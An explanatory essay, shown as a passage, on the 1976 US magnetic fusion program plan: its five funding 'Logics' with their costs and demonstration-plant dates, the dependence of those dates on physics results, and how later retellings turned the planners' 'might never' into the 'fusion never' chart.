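# The 1976 US fusion plan, the underfunding explanation, and how to score forecasts that depend on investment

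## Fusion research in 1976 and the agency that wrote the plan

In July 1976, the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) published its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* for building a power plant that would make electricity from nuclear fusion, the process that heats the Sun. The plan gave several possible dates for the plant, each tied to a different level of yearly funding. Over the following decades, Congress provided far less than the faster schedules assumed, and nobody has yet built the plant. Supporters of fusion now often cite the plan as proof that the technology is late because the government would not pay for it.

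### Fusing deuterium and tritium

Fusion joins two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one and releases energy. Existing nuclear power stations instead split heavy nuclei. The easiest pair to fuse is deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their reaction yields a helium nucleus and a neutron, and the neutron carries about four fifths of the energy. A power plant would catch the neutrons in a thick blanket around the fuel and use the heat to raise steam for a turbine.

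Both nuclei carry a positive charge, so they repel each other and fuse only if they collide at great speed. Reaching that speed requires heating the fuel to roughly 100 million degrees Celsius, which strips electrons from their atoms and turns the gas into a plasma, a mixture of free electrons and bare nuclei. But two nuclei that approach each other are about a thousand times more likely to scatter than to fuse, according to Dean's *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research* (2002). The reactor therefore has to hold the fuel together while each nucleus collides many times.

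Physicists measure this by multiplying the plasma's density by its energy confinement time, which is roughly how long the plasma would stay hot if the heating stopped. A high density can make up for a short confinement time, and vice versa. Deuterium and tritium needed at most a tenth of the product and a fifth of the temperature of any other fuel that the Energy Research and Development Administration considered. The planners therefore chose this fuel for the first reactors despite its drawbacks. The neutrons make the reactor's structure radioactive, tritium is also radioactive, and the plant has to breed its own tritium from lithium.

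Physicists usually rate a fusion machine by Q, the fusion power the plasma releases divided by the heating power its operators supply. They call Q = 1 scientific breakeven. A power plant needs a much higher Q because a turbine turns only part of the heat into electricity and the heating systems waste some of the electricity they draw. Neutrons also carry four-fifths of the fusion energy out of the plasma, and only the fifth carried by helium keeps the fuel hot. At Q = 1, this self-heating is a fifth of what the operators supply, so the plasma still depends mostly on outside heat. A plasma that stays hot after the operators switch off the heating has reached ignition. In *Starpower* (1987), the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress on technical matters, counted the science as proven only when a reaction gives back many times the energy put into it.

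### Magnetic bottles

No solid container can withstand a plasma at these temperatures, but magnetic fields can guide charged particles away from the walls. By 1976 the United States was funding research on several shapes of magnetic field, and the planners focused mostly on three.

The tokamak, a Soviet design, holds the plasma in a doughnut-shaped ring. An electric current through the plasma heats it and helps to confine it. In 1968 Soviet scientists announced much better confinement in a tokamak than other machines had achieved. After Western researchers confirmed the result, the other national programmes turned to the design.

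In its simplest form, a magnetic mirror is a straight magnetic bottle with stronger fields at the ends to turn escaping particles back, though some still leak out. Designs for mirror reactors in the mid-1970s assumed a Q of only 1.0 to 1.1, and the Energy Research and Development Administration wanted two or three times that to ease the engineering. The theta pinch works in short pulses, in which a sudden magnetic field implodes a dense plasma and then squeezes it to heat it further. In a straight tube, the plasma streams out of both ends so quickly that a reactor would have to be many kilometres long without some way to plug them. Bending the tube into a ring removes the ends but makes it hard to keep the plasma centred.

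The planners judged the tokamak closest to a power plant, but it still fell far short of one. Fusion researchers give temperatures in thousands of electronvolts (keV), and one keV corresponds to about 11.6 million degrees. A reactor needs about 10 keV. In the machines of the time, electrons reached 1 to 2 keV and the nuclei, which do the fusing, reached 0.5 to 1.5 keV. The plan's figures for tokamaks show other gaps besides temperature. The middle column gives the design targets of the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), which ERDA had already decided to build at Princeton.

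| | Experiments around 1976 | TFTR, planned for 1981 | Power reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma temperature | 1–2 keV (electrons) | 5–10 keV | about 10 keV |
| Heating power from particle beams | about 0.3 MW | about 20 MW | about 100 MW (beams or radio waves) |
| Plasma radius | about 0.5 m (largest new machine) | 1.1 m (vacuum chamber) | 2–4 m |
| Current in the plasma | about 1 million amperes (same machine, by design) | up to 2.5 million | about 10 million |

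The 0.5-metre machine was the Princeton Large Torus, which had started up only in December 1975. Researchers could not just extrapolate from existing measurements to reactor size, because theory predicted that heat leakage from a plasma would change significantly once electrons passed 1 to 2 keV. Experiments in 1976 were only beginning to reach those temperatures. The planners knew this and intended to use the Princeton machine to explore that range.

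### From experiment to power plant

Arguments about the plan often conflate machines with very different purposes. A physics experiment such as the Princeton Large Torus is built to study how a plasma behaves. It runs on ordinary hydrogen or deuterium and releases next to no fusion power. TFTR was to be the first tokamak to burn deuterium and tritium, but it would do so in pulses a few minutes apart and would generate no electricity.

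An engineering test reactor produces a steady supply of fusion neutrons so that engineers can learn what the neutrons do to steel, magnets and blankets. The planners wanted to follow it with an experimental power reactor, the first machine to reliably produce more electricity than it consumed. The demonstration plant, or DEMO, would come next, and the plan's dates are for its first operation. A DEMO has to resemble a commercial station closely enough for electricity companies to judge from it what a fusion plant would cost to build and run, and how often it would break down. The government's part would mostly end there, and private industry would build the commercial plants.

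A successful physics experiment answers a fairly small share of the questions. The Energy Research and Development Administration listed twenty-one areas in which a DEMO needed tested answers. Four were physics, and the other seventeen were engineering and technology, including superconducting magnets, tritium handling, materials, plant maintenance and economics.

### The oil embargo and ERDA

At the start of the 1970s, magnetic fusion was a small research programme of about $30 million a year inside the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran both civilian and military nuclear work. In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut off shipments to the United States. Within weeks, President Richard Nixon told Congress that the country faced its worst energy shortages since the Second World War, and his government adopted the goal of energy self-sufficiency by 1980. Robert Conn, a fusion engineer,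 recalls officials asking fusion scientists, "What can you deliver, and on what timetable?" According to *Reflections on Fusion’s History and Implications for Fusion’s Future* (Conn, 1999), the magnetic fusion budget had passed $300 million a year by the end of the decade.

In *Oil crisis stalled cars, but jumpstarted a supercomputing revolution* (2007), Alvin Trivelpiece, an assistant director of the Commission's fusion division in 1973, says more bluntly of the expansion, "It wouldn't have happened without the oil embargo." Both men were insiders looking back, and the embargo was probably not the only cause. Nixon had asked Congress to reorganise energy research in 1971, two years before the embargo. OTA also credited the tokamak results, the environmental movement and growing opposition to ordinary nuclear power. Still, the embargo brought the urgency, although fusion was a poor remedy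 for the crisis because the country was short of oil and gas that winter and fusion could offer electricity only decades later.

The crisis also produced ERDA. President Gerald Ford signed the law creating the agency in October 1974, and it opened in January 1975. It inherited the fusion programme, the national laboratories and most of its staff from the abolished Atomic Energy Commission. According to *A History of the Energy Research and Development Administration* (Buck, 1982), 7,222 employees transferred to ERDA, and its estimated first-year budget was $3.6 billion, spread over coal, solar, geothermal, conservation, nuclear power and weapons. ERDA's first national energy plan, in 1975, listed fusion, solar electricity and the breeder reactor (a fission reactor that makes more fuel than it burns) among the nearly inexhaustible sources for the years after 2000. The new Department of Energy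 absorbed ERDA in the autumn of 1977, about fifteen months after the fusion plan came out.

### Who wrote the plan

Robert Hirsch started the planning in December 1975. He had led the government's fusion programme since 1972 and had pushed it towards a machine that could reach breakeven with real fusion fuel. In the spring of 1976 he moved up to run ERDA's solar, geothermal and advanced energy work, and Edwin Kintner, the director of the Division of Magnetic Fusion Energy, guided and approved the planning. Stephen Dean, one of Kintner's assistant directors, chaired the planning committee and signed the acknowledgements. Dean later became president of Fusion Power Associates, a foundation that promotes fusion research, and wrote several of the histories that accounts of the plan rely on. In *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004), he calls the 1970s the field's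 "Golden Age".

About forty outside scientists and engineers also advised the committee. Most of them, including Conn, then at the University of Wisconsin, worked at laboratories, universities and companies that held fusion contracts. The people who estimated the cost of fusion were therefore largely the people who would spend the money, which is a reason to look for outside checks on their estimates. The estimates could still be right, and it is hard to see who else could have made them in 1976.

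The plan consisted of an executive summary and four volumes. Most later readers have known only the first volume, a 59-page summary. The other three, which contain the detailed costs and schedules, were long out of print until they appeared online, as Fusion Power Associates' *Magnetic Confinement Fusion Program Plan Posted* (2021) announced. Dean's committee warned in the abstract that the plan was "not a roadmap to be followed blindly to the end goal". The committee offered several schedules because ERDA's leadership, the White House budget office and Congress would decide how badly the country needed fusion, how high a priority to give it and how much to pay for it. The fusion division could only tell them what it expected to achieve at each level of support.

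### Counting the money

Two distinctions matter for any comparison between the plan and what the government later spent. One is between current and constant dollars. Current dollars are the sums that appear in a budget in the year when Congress votes them. Constant dollars remove inflation by expressing every year's money in the prices of one chosen year. ERDA's planners put their long-range budgets in the dollars of fiscal year 1978, which ran from October 1977 to September 1978. (The government had just moved the start of its fiscal year from July to October, as OTA notes, and budget tables of the period have an extra quarter in 1976 to cover the change.)

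Inflation was high enough in this period to make unadjusted budget comparisons misleading. Conn estimates that the dollar lost about half its value between 1977 and 1982. That looks a little high, since consumer prices rose by about 60 per cent, which implies a loss closer to two fifths. Even with the smaller loss, $300 million in 1982 bought what roughly $190 million had bought in 1977. The plan gives its yearly totals out to the 1990s in constant dollars, but its $228 million construction cost for TFTR includes an allowance for future price rises.

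The other distinction is between operating money and construction money. Operating money pays for people, experiments, theory and component development. Construction money pays for large new machines, each listed in the budget as a separate named project. Laboratory equipment has its own smaller line. Operating budgets tend to change gradually, while construction budgets rise sharply when work on a machine begins and fall sharply when it is finished. In the Energy Research and Development Administration's five-year budget, operating money rose from $120 million in fiscal 1976 to $183 million in fiscal 1977. Construction money rose from under $18 million to $97.5 million, of which $80 million was for TFTR.

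The plan's reference schedule totalled $15.5 billion, of which about $9.0 billion was for operations, $5.5 billion for construction and $1 billion for equipment. A programme can therefore keep its scientists at work for years on a respectable operating budget and never build the next machine. The plan's well-known charts of yearly funding come in two versions, one showing only the operating budget and the other the total, so readers need to check which one they are looking at.

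A statement such as "a plant by this date, if the government spends this much" is a conditional forecast. The government did not spend what the 1976 plan assumed. According to the underfunding explanation, fusion missed its dates because of this shortfall. That could be true, but the same explanation could also be used to defend a forecast that would have failed with full funding. Does the missing money excuse the missed dates? And how can anyone score a conditional forecast when the investment it assumed never came? The same problem arises with forecasts of AI systems that are expected once developers have bought enough computing power.

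## The five funding cases and the dates attached to them

The planners at the Energy Research and Development Administration grouped the decisions outside their control under three "policy variables": the need for fusion, the nation's intent and the funding. To cover the range of possible decisions, they drew up five programmes called Logics, numbered from I, a modest research effort, to V, the fastest programme they thought possible.

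### When each case starts a new machine

The Logics differ in their budgets and in the rule for starting the next large machine. In Logic I, the government funds research at an arbitrary level to build up basic understanding, with no sequence of machines and no date. At this pace, the planners wrote, "a practical fusion power system might never be built", but elsewhere they expected Logic I to lead to a DEMO "far out in time". A chart that became popular decades later labels this case "fusion never", without the planners' "might".

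In Logic II, the budget grows, but funding still determines the pace. Machines already under way are funded first, and a new one waits until there is money for it. In Logic III, a new machine starts when the science justifies it. The planners called its funding "ample but reasonably limited" and assumed that the research would show adequate progress. In Logic IV, a machine starts as soon as the programme has defined the need for it. Researchers work on a great many problems in parallel, and money is a secondary constraint. In Logic V, managers immediately get whatever they reasonably ask for, and builders finish each large machine as quickly as is practical.

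| Case | Name in the plan | What holds up the next machine | DEMO date in words | Year used for costing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Level of effort research | No sequence of machines | None | None |
| Logic II | Moderately expanding, sequential | Money | Early 21st century | 2005 |
| Logic III | Aggressive | Scientific justification | Late 1990s | 1998 |
| Logic IV | Accelerated | A defined need | Early to mid-1990s | 1993 |
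| Logic V | Maximum effective effort | How fast anyone can build | Around 1990 | 1990 |

The single years are more precise than the planners' own descriptions. For Logic IV, they wrote "early to mid-1990's" and costed the programme to 1993. That year is the early end of their range, so quoting it alone as the forecast makes the forecast look more optimistic than it was.

The 1998 date, for Logic III, has by far the most detailed planning behind it. According to Fusion Power Associates, the second of the plan's four volumes gives costs and schedules for the Logics, while the third and fourth, 408 pages in total, cover only the first five years of Logic III. The detailed planning stops in fiscal 1982, and everything later is a long-range projection.

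### What each case would cost

The planners added up everything the government would spend from fiscal 1978 until the DEMO first ran. They gave no total for Logic I, which has no DEMO to count up to. The other totals, in billions of FY1978 dollars, are:

| | Logic II | Logic III | Logic IV | Logic V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 10.8 |
| Operations | 10.1 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 8.5 |
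| Equipment | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Total** | **16.2** | **15.5** | **14.8** | **20.1** |
| Years of spending | 28 | 21 | 16 | 13 |

From Logic II to Logic IV, the plant arrives sooner and the program costs less, because the three cases include nearly the same machines but keep the laboratories open for different lengths of time. Tokamak construction costs the same $2.63 billion in each. Under Logic II, operations average about $360 million a year for 28 years. Under Logic IV, they cost more each year, about $520 million, but end after 16 years, which saves nearly $2 billion.

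Logic V breaks the pattern because its construction bill nearly doubles. It funds two tokamak experimental power reactors instead of one. Outside the tokamak line, it funds six large physics experiments, four prototype reactors and two experimental power reactors, compared with four, two and one in Logic III. The DEMO costs $1.56 billion instead of $1.2 billion, and the other reactors also cost about 30 per cent more, presumably because they are rushed. Roughly half of the extra construction money goes on additional machines and half on higher prices. Logic V brings the DEMO forward by about three years and costs $5.4 billion more than Logic IV.

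The totals hide how steeply spending had to rise. The planners' yearly budgets, in millions of FY1978 dollars, show the climb:

| | Fiscal 1978 | Fiscal 1983 | Highest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic II | 303 | 389 | 855 (2000) |
| Logic III | 410 | 715 | 1,041 (1995) |
| Logic IV | 437 | 836 | 1,329 (1990) |
| Logic V | 650 | 2,196 | 2,196 (1983) |

The total magnetic fusion budget was $155 million in fiscal 1976. Logic V would have increased it more than tenfold in seven years, after adjusting for inflation. Even under Logic II, the slow case, Congress would have had to raise annual operating funding from $180 million to $500 million over nearly three decades, and add several hundred million dollars a year whenever a large machine was under construction.

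The saving from going faster also depends on treating a dollar spent in 2000 as equal to a dollar spent in 1980. The planners removed inflation but did not discount later spending, even though a government can put money to other uses until it needs it. Discounted at 5 per cent a year back to fiscal 1978, their yearly figures come to about $8.2 billion for Logic II, $9.5 billion for Logic III, $10.1 billion for Logic IV and $15.1 billion for Logic V, so each faster case costs more than the one before. Going faster could still be worthwhile, since a plant that arrives twelve years earlier is worth more too, but the plan does not show that it would cost nothing extra.

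The totals are given to the nearest million, but much of the arithmetic behind them is also rougher than that. From fiscal 1983, operating money in Logic III rises by exactly $10 million every year until 1998, and Logic II does the same from 1982. Equipment is mostly a tenth of operations. In all three slower cases, the prototype reactor costs $400 million, the experimental power reactor $800 million and the DEMO $1.2 billion. These were reasonable placeholders for machines nobody had designed, but well over half of the total comes from a rule of thumb, and most of the rest from round numbers.

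### Logic III, machine by machine

The reference option for Logic III is a series of four tokamaks with an engineering test reactor alongside. The dates below are for the reference tokamak path, and the costs cover only construction.

| Machine | Purpose | Start | Finish | Cost in FY1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFTR | Burn deuterium and tritium for the first time | Under way | 1981 | $228 million, including future inflation |
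| PEPR/ITR | Prototype power reactor, or a test of ignition | 1979 | 1985 | $400 million |
| FERF/ETR | Test materials and components under fusion neutrons | 1982 | 1988 | $500 million |
| EPR | Produce net electricity reliably | 1985 | 1991 | $800 million |
| DEMO | Show utilities a plant they could buy | 1991 | 1998 | $1,200 million |

TFTR was the only one of the five that the government went on to build. The planners expected it to be the step between small hydrogen experiments and the first power-producing reactor. They budgeted another $100 million for it between fiscal 1980 and 1983, probably for upgrades, since under Logic III they meant to add heating power to every large experiment.

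The planners left the next step open and gave it a double name. It could be a Prototype Experimental Power Reactor (PEPR), which would look something like a power station, or an Ignition Test Reactor (ITR), which would be built mainly to get a plasma to keep itself hot. The engineering test reactor, also called a Fusion Engineering Research Facility (FERF/ETR), was meant to supply neutrons, so it did not have to be a tokamak, and a mirror machine might work.

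The experimental power reactor (EPR) starts in the year the prototype is finished, and the DEMO starts in the year the EPR is finished, so engineers would have to begin both machines with almost no experience of running the previous one.

The overlap is even greater at the start of the chain, between TFTR and the prototype. TFTR was to start up in mid-1981, but the five-year budget includes $15 million for the prototype in fiscal 1979, which began in October 1978. By the end of fiscal 1982, when TFTR would have been running for little more than a year, the government would have committed $250 million of the prototype's $400 million. Waiting to see how TFTR performed before paying for the prototype would have added several years to the programme, with the same annual budgets.

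Logic III budgets $2.63 billion for construction on the tokamak line and $2 billion for other approaches. About six small "proof-of-principle" experiments would finish by 1982. The best two would lead to large hydrogen experiments, and one of those approaches would advance to a prototype. Magnetic mirrors had a separate path, with a large experiment in 1981 and a prototype in the late 1980s. The costing assumes three prototypes, two EPRs and one DEMO, so some of these machines were backups in case the tokamak failed. The planners added that not every machine would necessarily be built.

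### The results the dates assumed

Besides the three policy variables, the planners listed two technical ones, the results in physics and in engineering. The dates in the plan depend on these results as well as on the budget. The planners intended to judge the results at formal reviews called critical parameter assessments, in 1979 for tokamaks, 1982 for mirrors, and 1985 for the theta pinch and the remaining approaches.

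At each review, reviewers would mark the critical parameters as good, fair or poor. They would combine the marks into one grade for physics and another for engineering, and the two grades would guide the choice of the next machine. After a review, the division could move ahead, wait, retreat or change its approach.

For tokamaks in 1979, the evidence would have come from the Princeton Large Torus, which was already running, and from two machines due to start in early 1978. Doublet III, at the company General Atomic, would test whether a plasma with a non-circular cross-section could be confined with weaker, cheaper magnets. The Poloidal Divertor Experiment at Princeton would use extra magnetic fields to steer escaping particles away from the walls, because atoms knocked off the walls get into the plasma and cool it.

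The planners then traced what would happen to the schedule under different results, all within Logic III:

- On the reference path, the next step after the 1979 review is the prototype, and the DEMO runs in 1998.
- On the optimistic path, the programme skips the prototype and goes straight to an experimental power reactor in 1985. A second one follows in 1990 and the DEMO in 1995.
- On the pessimistic path, the programme first needs another large hydrogen experiment, finished in 1984. The prototype slips to 1991, the EPR to 1997 and the DEMO to 2005.
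- If the results are poor, the programme builds no new reactor. It waits until 1982 and reviews the tokamak again with results from TFTR and the upgraded machines. This path has no DEMO date.

They did the same for the other two main approaches.

| Year the DEMO first operates | Optimistic | Reference | Pessimistic | Poor results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokamak | 1995 | 1998 | 2005 | Reassess in 1982 |
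| Magnetic mirror | 2001 | 2004 | 2009 | Reassess |
| Toroidal theta pinch | 2004 | 2007 | 2012 | Reassess |

The Logic III budget was supposed to cover both the optimistic and pessimistic tokamak paths, which end ten years apart. Going from Logic IV, an accelerated programme, to Logic II, one that has to wait for money, delays the DEMO by twelve years. By the planners' estimates, then, the physics and engineering mattered almost as much as the budget. The comparison isn't exact, because the optimistic path builds a second EPR, the pessimistic path adds a large experiment, and the planners costed only the reference path in their summary.

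"Pessimistic" is also milder than it sounds. For the theta pinch, the optimistic path assumes good physics and good engineering, the reference path assumes good physics and fair engineering, and the pessimistic path assumes that both are fair. Approaches with poor marks go in the last column, which has no date, so 2005 was not the planners' worst case for the tokamak.

The date also depended on prompt decisions. The planners expected that if the 1979 review postponed the choice of a prototype until 1983, the DEMO would slip from 1998 to 2004 and might be a mirror machine. The four-year wait for better evidence would delay the DEMO by six years because the evidence, once available, might have to wait for the next fixed decision point. The planners noted that more frequent decision points would reduce the delay.

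The planners also worked backwards from the DEMO they wanted to what engineers would have to know before they could build it, a method they called roll-back planning. They listed twenty-one areas of physics and engineering, each of which had to pass through four kinds of test. Early tests would define the problem, and tests on models and machines would then give engineers high confidence in a solution. Definitive tests would show how the solution behaved at larger scale, and a full-scale prototype would show that it was ready for the DEMO. Under Logic III, every area had to finish these tests in time for the 1998 plant, so a good plasma would not be enough if, for example, the tritium system or the maintenance equipment was still at the second stage.

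The dates did not depend on the success of foreign programmes. Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union were planning or building large tokamaks, and the US planners estimated that American work made up about a third of the world effort. They wanted the programmes to complement each other, but they designed the American one so that it could reach a DEMO even if the others did nothing.

### Who would choose the Logic

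The planners treated the choice of Logic as a negotiation. The fusion division would propose goals, the officials and legislators above it would pick a Logic, and the division would then run experiments and use the results to revise its proposals. The budget and the results therefore affected each other. Depending on its results in 1979, the division could win more money or lose funding it already had.

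The need for fusion, the first of the policy variables, also depended on the other answers to the energy crisis. In the same month the plan came out, Robert Seamans, ERDA's administrator, appeared before a Senate subcommittee examining the agency's national energy plan. In his prepared statement in the U.S. Senate's *ERDA Long-Range Plan and Program* (1976), he kept fusion as one of the agency's three long-term options, and he wanted broad programmes so that the country would not bank "too heavily on a single energy resource". That was sensible for the country, but it also meant that ERDA could lose fusion and still have a long-term plan.

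Senator Dale Bumpers, who presided at the hearing, was impatient for a different reason. Foreign oil supplied about 40 per cent of American needs, up from 33 per cent before the embargo, and he thought the quickest way to reduce that dependence was to waste less energy. He complained of "lavish funding given exotic energy production technologies" while conservation got little. He did not name fusion, but it fits the description well.

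The need for fusion was still unsettled nine years later, when the Energy Department's *Magnetic Fusion Program Plan* (1985) tied the programme's schedule to technical, economic and political uncertainties about energy supply. The department expected those uncertainties to last for several decades.

### Risk, without probabilities

The planners wrote that it was "clearly" possible to aim at the same dates with less money, or at earlier dates with the same money, if the government accepted more risk. This meant doing less research and requiring fewer proven results before moving on to the next machine.

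Each budget is therefore in effect the price of a plant at a certain level of caution, which the planners never quantified. A bolder manager could have aimed for a 1998 DEMO with less than $15.5 billion, and a more cautious one might have spent the same $15.5 billion and aimed for 2005. Both could have claimed to be following the planners' reasoning.

The planners also concluded that the net change in risk under the faster Logics was "not possible to quantify" in general, and that managers would have to assess the risk at each step. Moving faster raises the risk because it leaves less time to learn from one machine before starting the next. A larger budget lowers it by paying for more research and for machines whose goals partly overlap, so that one can cover for another. The list of Logics therefore cannot be read as a list of equally likely dates. A 1990 plant under Logic V may have been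 much less likely than a 2005 plant under Logic II, or about as likely, and the plan does not settle which.

The plan gives no probabilities for its dates and words them cautiously. Under Logic II a DEMO "might operate" early in the 21st century, Logics III and IV "would be aimed at" their dates, and a plant around 1990 "would be the program goal" of Logic V. An aim is weaker than a forecast, since a manager can sensibly aim at a date that he expects to miss. Stephen Dean, who had chaired the planning committee, wrote in Nuclear News (2002) that a demonstration plant could have put fusion electricity on the grid if the government had built a series of advanced test facilities "in a timely fashion". His one-sentence summary includes the condition that the machines be built but omits the condition that they work well enough to justify the next ones.

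The forecast for Logic III was that a DEMO could run in about 1998 if Congress raised the budget from $410 million in fiscal 1978 to about $1 billion in the mid-1990s, the tokamak met at least its reference marks in 1979, the government then chose the prototype without delay, and each later machine succeeded in time for the next. The planners' alternative paths lean towards later dates. For the tokamak, good luck brings the DEMO forward by three years and moderately bad luck delays it by seven. For the mirror and the theta pinch, the figures are three years and five. With poor results, there is no DEMO date. Unless the planners thought the optimistic path much more likely than the pessimistic one, which they never said, the average of their scenarios falls after 1998 even with full funding.

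## The "fusion never" case and the chart that made it famous

The Energy Research and Development Administration's planners wrote that under Logic I a fusion power system "might never be built", but also that a DEMO would come "far out in time". They did not say which of these outcomes they thought more likely. Their year-by-year cost tables start at Logic II, and Logic I appears only as a curve on the graphs of yearly budgets.

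In the Idea Machines podcast interview *Fusion, Planning, Programs, and Politics with Stephen Dean*, Dean credits Robert Hirsch with the idea of drawing up five plans to cover the government's possible choices. One of these plans, Logic I, describes a research budget with no power plant at the end of it. The "fusion never" warning follows almost from that definition, since a programme with no sequence of machines leading to a plant might well never build one.

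### From "might never" to "never"

In his 2004 history, Dean plotted the Logic III budget, with its machines marked along the curve, against the money Congress had provided since fiscal 1976, both in 1978 dollars. He added the budgets that later review panels had recommended but left out Logic I. Readers could see from the graph how far the programme had fallen short of the 1998 schedule, but not whether the money it received would ever have led to a plant.

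The comparison with Logic I reached a wide audience in April 2012. Fusion Power Associates' *MIT Students and Researchers Weigh in on Fusion Issues* (2012) announced that a group from MIT had answered questions from readers of Slashdot, a technology news site. One reader had asked when fusion would power his house. The group's reply, in Slashdot's *MIT Fusion Researchers Answer Your Questions*, included a graph "based on" the 1976 plan, with funding in 2012 dollars. It showed four paths to a reactor, a black line for actual funding, and a "business-as-usual" case "that would never lead to a reactor", where the planners had written "might".

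The group did not say there who had drawn the graph. The answer containing it came from "MIT Researchers" collectively, although one member, Geoff Olynyk, signed a different answer about his own research on sudden losses of plasma confinement. The phrase "fusion never" appears neither in the answer with the graph nor in the plan's summary volume. It could conceivably appear in the second volume, which discusses all five Logics at greater length, but more likely someone shortened the planners' "might never be built" to fit a label on a chart.

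The MIT group had a reason to make the case forcefully, because the government was proposing to close Alcator C-Mod, the tokamak they worked on. They asked readers to write to Congress. But the rest of their answer is milder than the graph. They gave the official schedule as a DEMO in about 2040 and commercial plants in about 2050, and wrote that with more money "we would be getting there quicker". Both statements suggest they thought existing funding could eventually lead to fusion power. The 2040 date depended on ITER, a large international tokamak under construction in France, so "never" can only have referred to the United States working alone on a level budget.

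Later versions dropped that context. *1978 Proposal for fusion energy funding vs. actual* (2013), a post on the American political site Daily Kos, blamed conservative policies for the lack of a fusion reactor and cited the graph as proof that funding had been too low to achieve fusion. The post put the national fusion budget at $3 million a year, when it was in the hundreds of millions. It also sent readers to a graph in the plan that covers only operating funds, so anyone who compared that graph with total spending would have understated the shortfall.

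The best-known version appeared in the New Yorker in October 2021. The blogger Steger (2021) and Slashdot's *Can Nuclear Fusion Put the Brakes on Climate Change?* both reproduced the passage. According to the magazine, the 1976 study projected fusion energy by 1990 if spending were around nine billion of today's dollars a year, and "Fusion Never" if it were about one billion. The British physicist Steven Cowley added that the country had spent about that much, "the maximum amount you could spend in order to never get there".

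Consumer prices rose a little more than fourfold between 1978 and 2021, so the magazine's $9 billion is about what Logic V would cost in its most expensive year, fiscal 1983. Logic V's average over thirteen years is about $6.5 billion. The magazine's $1 billion is about $240 million in FY1978 dollars. Logic II, which does lead to a plant, starts only about a quarter above that, though its budget then keeps rising.

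Cowley may have meant the remark as a joke, but many people take it literally, as if there were a threshold below which money is wasted and above which it buys a power plant. The planners did not calculate one. They called the funding level of Logic I arbitrary and estimated no costs between it and Logic II, so their curves can't show where such a threshold would be.

### Whether a small budget can ever build a plant

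The host of Idea Machines gives a reason to believe in a threshold anyway. He says that below a certain level, a country can fund fusion continually and never get a useful energy source, because it will never have enough money to build the demonstration machines. The planners' own cost estimates can be used to test this claim.

The four machines that follow TFTR on the reference path, up to and including the DEMO, cost $2.9 billion to build. Suppose, for illustration, that Congress provides a flat $200 million a year in FY1978 dollars and running the laboratories takes $150 million of it. The remaining $50 million a year would take 58 years to pay for the machines. A programme that began in fiscal 1978 would still finish, in about 2036, three decades later than Logic II.

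The answer depends heavily on how much of the budget goes on running the laboratories:

| Operations (illustrative, $ million a year) | Left for construction | Years to pay for $2.9 billion of machines |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 80 | 36 |
| 150 | 50 | 58 |
| 180 | 20 | 145 |
| 200 | 0 | Never |

These figures are realistic. The real operating budgets for fiscal 1976 and 1977 were close to the first and third rows, before adjusting for inflation. A manager who kept the whole 1977 programme running on $200 million a year would have had almost nothing left to build with. With the New Yorker's billion, or $240 million in FY1978 dollars, and $150 million for operations, the wait falls to 32 years and the plant arrives in about 2010, only five years later than under Logic II, even though this budget is supposed to lead to "never".

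But simple division makes the small budget look more workable than it is. At $50 million a year, the experimental power reactor would take 16 years to build and the DEMO 24. Under Logic II, the planners allowed eight years for the DEMO and up to $250 million a year, which is more than the entire budget in the illustration. Spreading a power plant's construction over 24 years would make little sense, because parts would age and the design would be outdated before the plant ran.

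New machines also cost money to run, and that matters more. Suppose the total budget stays at $200 million a year, while operating costs start at $150 million and rise by $1 million a year. The money left for construction then falls to zero after 50 years, having paid for about $1.3 billion of machines. That is less than half of what the programme needs, so the plant is never built. Under Logic II, the planners assumed operating costs would grow ten times as fast.

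So a flat budget can lead to "never", but the government has ways to avoid this. It can close older experiments to pay for new ones, although operating money also pays to develop the magnets, materials and tritium systems that a DEMO needs. It can also share the cost of the big machines. The Scientist's *Fusion Needs More Money or More Collaboration*, an extract from OTA's 1987 report, explains that the Department of Energy could not meet its schedule on existing budgets and needed either much more American money or much closer collaboration between national programmes.

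### Staff, facilities and political will

A small budget might also end a programme gradually, as experienced engineers leave without training successors, machines age, and politicians stop expecting a power plant. These are reasonable fears, but the planners did not argue for any of them in the summary volume, which does not cover how Logic I's staff or facilities would fare over several decades.

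The later history gives the argument some support. In 1990 an advisory panel told the Department of Energy to aim for a DEMO in 2025. According to Dean, when Congress cut the budget in the mid-1990s, it also told the department to move away from a schedule and concentrate on the underlying science. The department's fusion advisers then described a restructured programme with no date for a DEMO, and by 2004 Dean thought the engineering side was "a skeleton of what it once was".

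AIP's *Fusion Energy Advisory Committee Report* (1996) records that Congress told the advisers to assume a "constant level of effort", nearly the planners' name for Logic I. They took this to mean $250 million a year, only about $100 million in FY1978 dollars, and found that a significantly lower budget would lead to "a very painful conflict" among the programme's goals. In 1999 Michael Holland, who examined the fusion budget at the White House, told a meeting, "we see fusion as a science program and not an energy technology program". By then the government had adopted both Logic I's purpose and something like its budget.

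Yet the restructured programme had not abandoned power plants altogether. Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, written before the fiscal 2001 budget debate, describes it as still planning its way towards a practical fusion power plant. Conn thinks scientific progress may have helped to protect a minimum budget in lean years, though it never won a large and lasting increase. There is a case for such a minimum, because a government with more money or a worse energy problem could take up fusion later. In 1979 GAO's *Fusion*, a report by Congress's auditors, found that continued funding was necessary to "keep this energy option open".

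Research spending can also make the eventual plant cheaper. The MIT group listed several advances from the previous 10 to 15 years, which they called "very lean times for funding". The advances included a new way of running a tokamak that holds heat well while expelling impurities, and better computer models of turbulence. Some MIT students were designing a smaller reactor that private companies might be able to afford. If such work succeeded, the $2.9 billion in the illustration would be too high, and the wait would be shorter.

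"Might never" was therefore a fair description of Logic I. The planners gave no reasons that would justify "never". The two best reasons, gradually rising operating costs and a government that gives up on the goal, come from arithmetic and from events after 1976, respectively.

### Physics, foreign money and guessed prices

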